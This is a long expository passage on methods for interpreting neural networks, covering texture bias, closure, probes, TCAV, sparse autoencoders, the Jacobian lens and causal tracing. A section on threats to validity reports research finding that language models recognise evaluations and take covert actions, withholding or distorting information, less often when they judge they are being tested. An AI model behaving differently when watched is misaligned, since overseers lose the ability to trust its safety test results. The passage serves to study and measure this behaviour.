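People and four convolutional networks classified these pictures. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. Among the answers that named one of the two conflicting categories, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Many pictures were hard for both people and networks, so these figures exclude a substantial share of answers, which matched neither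 category.

To find the cause, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue to the category. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. The share of shape choices was 81%, up from 22% with the original training data, so the network's architecture does not fix the preference for texture. They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. It had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones. This suggests that training on ordinary photographs leads to a preference for texture because small patches are nearly enough to classify them, so training can largely succeed without producing a network that combines the patches into an outline.

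Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They point out that the texture in the merged pictures included colours and pieces of outline, and that it also covered the background, which gave texture more of the picture. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also object to the forced choice, because when two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

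Instead, they suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape (the form of an object's parts). To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks retained.

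| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with text) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. If it relied on texture alone, it should have lost little, because each square still contains the same texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence in some of them.

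Their evidence against a texture bias is less clear. By their own measures, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the fine texture in place, so the 80% probably overstates how well the network manages without texture. Even with that texture left, the network lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet, which could hurt a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The dispute is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a mass of bottles as texture, although each bottle has a form that Burgert's group would call local shape.

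Both sets of results fit a network that relies more on small regions than on the whole outline. The warning about the elephant map therefore still holds, but "networks prefer texture" is too broad, because what a network relies on depends on how it was trained and on which images. In the same study, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied most on texture. A toolmaker would have to measure what their particular network relies on. The suppression test can do this, but it gives an average over many images and does not explain a single prediction.

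### Completing a broken triangle

People who see three separate corners in the right positions perceive a triangle. Early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists called this tendency closure. Kim cites filling in missing lines as something researchers may wrongly assume machines do. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks do anything similar.

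They drew three kinds of picture: a complete triangle, three corners in alignment, and the same corners turned so that they no longer suggest a triangle. The visible edges at each corner were between 3 and 29 pixels long, which left from 95% down to 50% of each side missing. Psychologists often measure closure by how fast people respond, but these networks do the same amount of computation for every picture. The researchers therefore compared activations near the output end of the network. If c is the complete triangle, a the aligned corners, d the disordered ones and f(x) the list of activations for picture x, the closure score is

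C = s(f(a), f(c)) − s(f(d), f(c))

where s is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, C would be 0.3. A positive score means that the network represents the complete triangle more like the aligned corners than like the disordered ones.

Aligned corners also share more pixels with a complete triangle, which could produce a positive score without any closure. To prevent this, the researchers always compared pictures that differed in rotation and position. They also checked the measure on two small networks whose behaviour they already knew. One had learned to separate disordered corners from the other pictures, and its score rose steadily with the length of the visible edges. The other had learned only to tell black backgrounds from white ones and scored zero throughout.

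Inception showed the rising pattern when trained on ImageNet. It showed no closure when trained on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. The effect was weaker when the network was trained on photographs with random labels, or left untrained with random weights. Closure is therefore strongest in a network that has learned to generalise to new photographs, but it also occurs in some networks that haven't.

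Kim and colleagues suggest that convolution, compression and correct labels explain the differences. Convolution, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, already favours some closure, and a small network without it showed none. Even to memorise random labels, Inception has to compress 67,500 input numbers into 2,048 activations, which may lead it to pick up regularities in the photographs. Correct labels also push it to represent the structure that makes something a particular kind of object. The experiments support the roles of convolution and labels, but the role of compression is still a conjecture.

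An earlier behavioural study by Baker and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They adapted a network to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, then added noise to the pictures to find out which pixels affected its answers. In people, this procedure reveals the imaginary edges, but pixels along those edges had no detectable influence on the network. The two results are compatible because a network can represent aligned corners as triangle-like without responding to the empty space between them. A saliency map may therefore not highlight the gap even if the network exhibits closure.

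### Watching agents and intervening in them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers can tell little from the reward alone about what the agents have learned. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) give the example of three agents that earn reward by moving to any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar rewards, although the agents had gone to different hills.

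Their method sorts behaviours using nothing but recordings of what the agents did. It assumes that a hidden variable z describes the behaviour of the group, and that a further variable z_i, which depends on z, describes agent i. The probability of the group's combined action a in situation s is then

π(a | s) = ∫ [ Π_i π_i(a_i | s, z_i) · p(z_i | z) ] · p(z) dz_1 … dz_N dz

A neural network learns values for a group variable and for a variable for each agent, which it can use to reproduce the recorded actions. A penalty during training keeps each agent's variable close to what the group's variable predicts. Recordings with similar values form clusters, which a researcher can inspect for the whole group or for one agent.

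In one test, two agents earned a reward if both stood in region A, or if one stood in A and the other in B. Each agent had learned to go to either region, and of the four possible combinations, the method found exactly the three that earn a reward. Omidshafiei and colleagues also applied it to 400 recordings of a hide-and-seek game, taken from four stages of training that people had labelled with descriptions such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". The clusters matched the labels well, but each label belonged to a single stage, so any difference in movement between the stages could have produced the same clusters, whether or not it was the difference that the label describes.

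Recordings also leave it unclear whether the agents respond to one another. Niko Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), describes three pursuers chasing an evader. In one version, the pursuers could not see each other. They looked coordinated, but each was following a fixed role, closing in from the same angle every time. Changing the speeds revealed this. These pursuers failed once they moved at 80% of the evader's speed or less, while pursuers that could see their teammates still succeeded at 50%.

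Grupen, Jaques and colleagues made a more direct test possible by changing how they built the agents (*Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, 2022). Each agent first estimates a set of named quantities, such as its teammate's position and orientation, and then chooses its action from those estimates alone. A researcher can overwrite an estimate during play and measure the effect on the reward. If an agent coordinates with its teammate, corrupting its estimates of the teammate should lower the reward.

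The researchers tried this in a cooking game where two agents could either work together or cook separately. In one trained pair, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes, and the reward collapsed when the researchers overwrote the agents' estimates about their teammates. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side of the kitchen, and the same intervention did no harm. The researchers then overwrote one estimate at a time in the cooperating pair and found that only the teammate's orientation mattered. Unfamiliar values might have disrupted the agents for some other reason, so the researchers repeated the test with values from normal play and got the same result. Agents retrained without orientation among their concepts came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup.

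The effect of an intervention can still suggest the wrong mechanism. In another game from the thesis, agents harvest fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a river. When Grupen overwrote agents' estimates, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together, and the two stood idle more often and closer to each other. They appeared to be coordinating, but a comparison of the effects of all the interventions indicated that agent 1 was using the level of pollution and the orientation of agent 4, which cleaned the river, to decide when to collect fruit. Without accurate estimates of these, it collided with agent 2.

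This technique works only on agents designed for it. Researchers who study language-model agents usually have to start from records of what the agents wrote. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies sparse autoencoders and language-model summaries to training runs of the negotiation game Diplomacy. It reports patterns such as role-playing and switching languages. To establish what causes such a pattern, researchers would have to change the suspected cause and run the agents again.

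### Psychology experiments on language models

Language models can take many psychological tests unchanged because the tests consist of text. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) review this work and explain how to do it well. Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare models' scores, but they use psychological experiments to find out what produces the answers. They start with a hypothesis that a model will respond one way if it has a certain ability and another way if it doesn't.

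A model may give the expected response without having the ability being tested, because something simpler may have produced it. The experiment needs a control condition that would expose the simpler cause. A model may also have the ability and fail to show it. People who can add still make mistakes, so psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion.

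*Playing repeated games with large language models*, published by Akata, Schulz and colleagues in 2025, illustrates the distinction between what a model can predict and how it acts. In one game, two players prefer different options but earn nothing unless they choose the same one, so a fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option when its partner alternated, which suggested that it had failed to detect the pattern. But when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it learned to do so correctly, and it played better when they asked for the prediction before each choice.

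In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to several language models. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers also varied the wording, since someone with a settled view would give opposite answers to "Should I do it?" and "Should I refrain from doing it?" Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, so their advice reversed with the wording. With only one wording, the researchers would have mistaken part of this habit for a moral preference. They also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The comparison suggested that the biases towards inaction and towards "no" both arise at that stage. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the designs are of more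 lasting use than the results.

### Threats to validity

Classic psychological problems appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may have seen them in training and could answer them from memory. Hagendorff and colleagues report that early language models often showed human-like reasoning errors, which had largely disappeared from later ones. Better reasoning could explain the change, but so could training data that included the problems and their solutions. They recommend keeping the structure of a problem while changing its wording, characters and order, or generating new problems by program. Comparing a model's scores on the original and changed versions gives a rough measure of how much it relies on memory, because a model that reasons out the answer should do about equally well on both.

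Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, as happened with the moral dilemmas. Models may also favour the last option or words that are common in their training data. An experimenter who uses a single prompt can't separate these effects from the one under study. Experimenters can address this by treating prompts as a sample, testing many versions of each task with the answer options in every order. If free-text answers need scoring, a result should also hold under more than one scoring method.

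A test made for people may not measure the same thing in a model. A personality questionnaire works because people who agree with one statement about being outgoing tend to agree with the others. In *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) compared such patterns in people and three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the traits might not exist there at all, in which case an average score for "extraversion" would not measure a real trait. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do, and whether they predict what the model does in other tasks. Hagendorff and colleagues add that answers about personality or morality depend heavily on the prompt, so a researcher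 should attribute them to a model under a particular prompt and not to the model in general.

Models can also recognise that they are taking a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a higher probability to a random test item than to a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human baseline was 92%.

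There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) examined covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers altered models' written reasoning about whether they were in a test. Models took covert actions less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it did not. A good result on a safety test may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use.

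Researchers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real tasks and removing telltale details such as implausible names. They can then ask the model, in a separate run, whether the material looks like a test. They can also compare the model's behavior on versions of the same task with and without signs of testing. Even with these measures, the model may still notice a cue, and its written reasoning may not mention what affected its answer.

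### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a flawless behavioural experiment observes only inputs and outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, one program might add whole numbers below 1,000 by looking up the answer in a stored table, while another adds digit by digit and carries. They give the same answer for every pair in that range, so only larger numbers can distinguish them. Behavioural experiments make progress by finding such inputs. Slowing the pursuers distinguished fixed roles from teamwork, and shuffling the squares distinguished pure texture from local shape. But researchers have to think of an alternative mechanism before they can look for an input that would reveal it.

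Some different mechanisms produce the same output for every input. For example, a program that adds by counting up by ones gets the same sums as one that carries digits. In people, response times would help tell the two apart, because counting takes longer for larger numbers. Response times would not help in this way for a network that does the same amount of computation on every input.

Hagendorff and colleagues defend the use of psychological terms for models despite this gap. They argue that terms such as "intuition" help explain human behaviour even though these terms do not correspond to specific sets of neurons. Such terms may be enough to predict how a model will behave in similar situations. But a tool meant to explain how an answer came about needs evidence from inside the model, and that evidence raises the problem of identifiability, because it may not single out one explanation.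 The closure study looked inside Inception, but it only compared activations and did not test whether the model uses closure when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

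## Measuring which concepts a network represents

A network such as Inception turns a photograph of a zebra into many thousands of unlabeled activations. To find out whether the network represents stripes, researchers have to connect these activations with a human concept. They can choose the concept first and look for it in the activations, or let an algorithm find recurring patterns and then try to name them.

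### Probes

Researchers who have chosen a concept usually begin by training a probe to predict it from the activations. They collect photographs with and without stripes, run the network on each one without changing its weights, and record the activations a of one layer. A linear probe then learns a weight for each activation:

P(striped) = σ(w · a + b)

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, w holds the weights, and b is a constant. If the probe also works on new photographs, the layer carries information about stripes.

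A powerful probe can predict a concept accurately even when the network barely represents it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had an arbitrary tag. A linear probe reached about 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 71% on the arbitrary tags. A probe with an extra layer also reached 97% on parts of speech, but it reached 93% on the arbitrary tags, which it could only have memorised. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents them.

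A linear probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for contrast and one for stripes, and the network's zebra score equals the contrast activation. A probe can read stripes from this layer perfectly, but changing the stripes activation would not change any of the network's predictions.

### Concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which goes further than probing. The user defines a concept with examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and also supplies random photographs. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The network needs no retraining, and "striped" does not have to be one of its classes.

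TCAV first trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped photographs from those of the random ones. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, scaled to length 1. Up to this point TCAV is an ordinary probe. It then measures how the zebra score changes when the activations of a photograph x move slightly in the direction of v:

S(x) = lim_(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

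where f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer and h is the calculation that the rest of the network performs to get from there to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 zebras, the score is 0.9. The score ignores the size of the effect, though a variant described in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages S(x) over the photographs instead.

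A high score can arise by chance, because any set of photographs produces some vector. This is clearest at the last layer before the output, where the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient ∇h is the same for every photograph, so S(x) has the same sign for all of them. The TCAV score is therefore 0 or 1 for practically any vector, and a meaningless vector would score 1 about half the time.

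Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from meaningless vectors. In well-known image classifiers, the concepts that passed this test included stripes for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

The test varies the random photographs but keeps the same striped ones. If the striped photographs share some other property, it will influence all 500 vectors. In the example with two activations, striped photographs might also tend to have high contrast. The classifier could then learn v = (0.6, 0.8), with 0.6 for contrast and 0.8 for stripes. The gradient of the zebra score is (1, 0), so S(x) = 0.6 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, although the zebra score doesn't depend on stripes.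 *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* shows that someone can also cause such errors on purpose, by making small, carefully chosen changes to the example images so that an irrelevant concept looks important or an important one looks irrelevant.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on photographs with the name of the class printed on them, and varied the share of images with the wrong name. Accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how far each network relied on the picture. TCAV scores followed this measure closely. People who saw saliency maps of the same networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours TCAV, but it is uneven because the researchers read the TCAV scores themselves.

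TCAV has also been applied to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The model often rated mild cases one grade too high. TCAV indicated that the model gave weight to small aneurysms and haemorrhages when grading mild cases, although doctors associate these signs more with the next grade up. A specialist could therefore see, in medical terms, what might need correcting in the model.

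### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself chess without human games to imitate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022) examines whether the system nevertheless acquired human chess concepts. Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik were co-authors.

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. A search program uses these to choose a move. The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluation formula people had written by hand. The formula separately scores material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and other features. The researchers added questions with definite answers, such as whether a player can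 capture the opponent's queen, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, and whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

For every concept, they fitted a separate linear probe to each block of layers at many points in training, using positions from human games. If c(x) is the value of the concept in position x and a(x) the list of activations, each probe minimises

Σ_x [c(x) − w · a(x) − b]² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

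The second sum penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which limits how much the probe can compute by itself. The results form a grid that shows the block and the stage of training at which each concept became readable. The early stages act as a control, since the positions and the type of probe stay the same and only the network changes.

Many of the concepts became much more readable during training, and readability generally rose through the early blocks and then levelled off. These concepts included threats of checkmate by the opponent, so the network holds some information about the opponent's options before any search begins. Material, however, became harder to read from the later blocks after about 100,000 of the million training steps, perhaps because by then the network had combined it with other considerations.

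The study also came closer to testing whether the network uses these concepts by modelling its estimate of who is winning. The researchers predicted this estimate from the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and fitted a weight for each type of piece. Early in training, the weights moved towards the values beginners learn from books, about 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. King safety and mobility gained influence later. This is still a correlation, but it involves the network's output and not only its activations.

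AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players. In the earliest recorded games, players strongly favoured opening by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they adopted alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with nearly equal probabilities for all first moves and narrowed them down. The king's pawn move became a serious option within about 10,000 training steps, or 1% of its training. In the Ruy Lopez, human masters long preferred to reply by advancing the rook's pawn. AlphaZero often came to prefer the Berlin Defence, which became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it to win the world title in 2000. However, separate training runs settled on different replies.

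Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his judgement, the version after 32,000 steps differed from the one after 16,000 mainly in its grasp of how much the pieces are worth. By 64,000 steps the program judged king safety better in unbalanced positions, and by 128,000 it was better at telling which attacks would succeed. This order, material first and king safety later, agrees with the results from the probes and from the model of the network's estimate. Kramnik's analysis also covers how the concepts work together in a game, which the probes could not measure. But it is one expert's interpretation, and he co-wrote the paper.

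Three kinds of evidence agree, so a coincidence is unlikely. The agreement does not show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, since no one changed its representation of king safety to see whether its moves changed. The probes could also find only concepts that people had already defined. Researchers later searched AlphaZero for concepts outside human chess and taught some to grandmasters.

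### Features found by an algorithm

To find concepts that nobody has thought of, researchers need a method that does not begin with a list of concepts. They can examine each neuron, a single activation in a layer, to see which inputs make it large. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored in these directions seldom interfere with one another if few of them occur at once.

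A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It rewrites activations a as a longer list of features z and then reconstructs a from the list:

z = ReLU(W_e · a + b_e)

â = W_d · z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards leaving most features at zero. Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature, and researchers try to name that feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

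*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features, many of which seemed to respond to one thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. By 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. These results raised hopes of listing all of a model's concepts, so that engineers could pick out those related to deception or bias.

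However, the training objective does not guarantee that an SAE will find the concepts the model uses. Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction u and "dog" by a direction v, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, so that a text about dogs produces u + v. An SAE with one feature for each concept has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on this text. An SAE with a single feature in the combined direction (u + v)/√2 reconstructs u + v equally well and has a penalty of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined dog feature and an "animal" feature that does not activate when the animal is a dog, so anyone monitoring the "animal" feature would miss texts about dogs. Researchers have found this pattern, called feature absorption, in real SAEs.

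Retraining an SAE can also change which concepts it finds. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams' maps of the same model differed, and that features that looked precise proved vaguer on closer inspection. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose retrained a large SAE for Llama 3 8B from a different random start, and only about 30% of its features reappeared.

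### How SAEs performed in tests

Researchers adapted the randomisation tests for saliency maps by training SAEs on language models with random weights and having another language model write and score descriptions of the features. The features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models. Features of trained models were sometimes more abstract, but the usual average scores did not show this difference. The scores may be similar because the text itself contains clean patterns, such as a particular word, that survive when a random network transforms them. A feature with a good description may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. Null models such as these random networks are equally important for checking claims about mechanisms.

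Another test was whether SAE features help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets for yes-or-no text classification. Some probes used all of a model's activations and others used a small number of SAE features. The researchers expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent gain when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset by its performance on held-out examples. SAEs also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

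Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), which tested how well probes detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the full activations performed almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes on SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team concluded that SAEs deserved a lower priority in its research.

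*Methodological disaster zone* also cites results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering the model towards them, on which SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that many features reflect the input but have little effect on the output. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering became two to three times as effective and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

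Most of these tests concern concepts that people could already name and label, which gives probes an advantage because they train directly on the labels. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are more useful for suggesting hypotheses, such as which properties of a headline attract readers, that researchers can then test by other means. This is a reasonable way to use SAEs, but it gives up the original hope that they would provide a reliable inventory of the concepts a network represents.

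### Words that a model is disposed to produce

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model can put into words. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and a person can report and reason with a piece of information once it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read from. Drawing on this theory, the researchers proposed that language models have something with a similar function. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

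Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token that every layer reads and adds to. If h_l,t is this list at layer l and token t, the method computes

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

J_l is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, that a small change at layer l has on the final layer at the same token and all later ones. Multiplying J_l · h_l, where h_l is the activations at layer l, by the matrix that normally converts the final layer into token scores gives a ranking of the words that these activations dispose the model to produce, now or later. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from an activation's role in one particular text. Each word in the vocabulary gets a vector, and the researchers call combinations of a few such vectors, usually at most 25, the J-space.

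In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest by an equal amount.

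The definition of the lens makes a gap like the one between 59% and 5% likely. The derivative of a word's score is the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest, and a step at right angles to it has no effect, to a first approximation. The J-space consists of averages of such derivatives. The experiment shows that an average over many prompts works in individual cases, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a special store of information.

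Other results depend less on the definition. The researchers instructed the model to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the instruction or the copied sentence. In another test, the model read the same passage after different questions. When asked to continue the passage, it used the correct past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about the time of the events. The model thus used the tense in both cases but represented its name in the J-space only when the task required the name. Gurnee and colleagues also report that a model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning.

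The researchers also applied the finding to safety tests, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes ranked high. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before. This fits the evidence from altering models' written reasoning that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The finding also suggested a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something in one situation could change how it behaves in another. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new J-space content. Using a finding about models to correctly predict the effect of a training method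 goes further than most work on SAEs.

The lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it has more word vectors than dimensions, the same activations can be split into words in many ways, and the researchers have to choose how many words to allow. The comparison with the brain is also loose, because signals in the brain's workspace travel back and forth, while the broadcast in a language model happens in one forward pass. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes invited responses from outside experts. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is by two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. Their questions led the Anthropic team to revise its work before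 publication. Such commentary is useful, but it cannot replace a replication by a separate group on other models.

### Whether most neurons have one main meaning

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped to establish this view, challenged it in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

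One of Cammarata's main examples is a neuron in the first version of Inception that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. It was long a textbook case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description is better than "cats and cars" because it correctly covers cases outside the original pair.

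Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", and also to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text that turned out to involve words with "pr" once decoded or translated.

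In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In the essay, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately. About 90% of these "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

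With a sample of 500, the random error around the 70% figure is about four percentage points. The standard for "one main meaning" matters much more. In the 2023 project, described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a score measured how well the explanation accounted for the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8 out of 1. A neuron can have one main meaning in Cammarata's sense and still fall short of that score, because its weaker responses may be hard to predict. *I Can See Everything* therefore warns against directly comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures, which also come from different models.

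People can find a common theme in almost any collection, so an audit like this needs a control. The judges could receive, without knowing it, examples drawn from two unrelated neurons or from a network with random weights. If they also found one main meaning in most of those, the 70% would be weak evidence. They could also write down a neuron's meaning and then predict its response to new inputs, as with the dobermann and the V shape.

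Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of the language model preliminary, with a technical paper still to come. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that describing a neuron's main meaning can guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates his concern with a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

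## Intervening inside a network and inferring a mechanism

Probes show what information activations contain. To learn which activations affect a network's output, researchers have to change them. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the activation carried something that affects the output. But several mechanisms can produce the same effect, so the result may not show which one the network uses.

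### Tracing a fact through a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for the place where a language model recalls a fact. Their models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, in which every layer adds two things to the residual stream, the list of numbers h at each token:

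h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here i is the token and l is the layer. The attention output a brings in information from earlier tokens. The output m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

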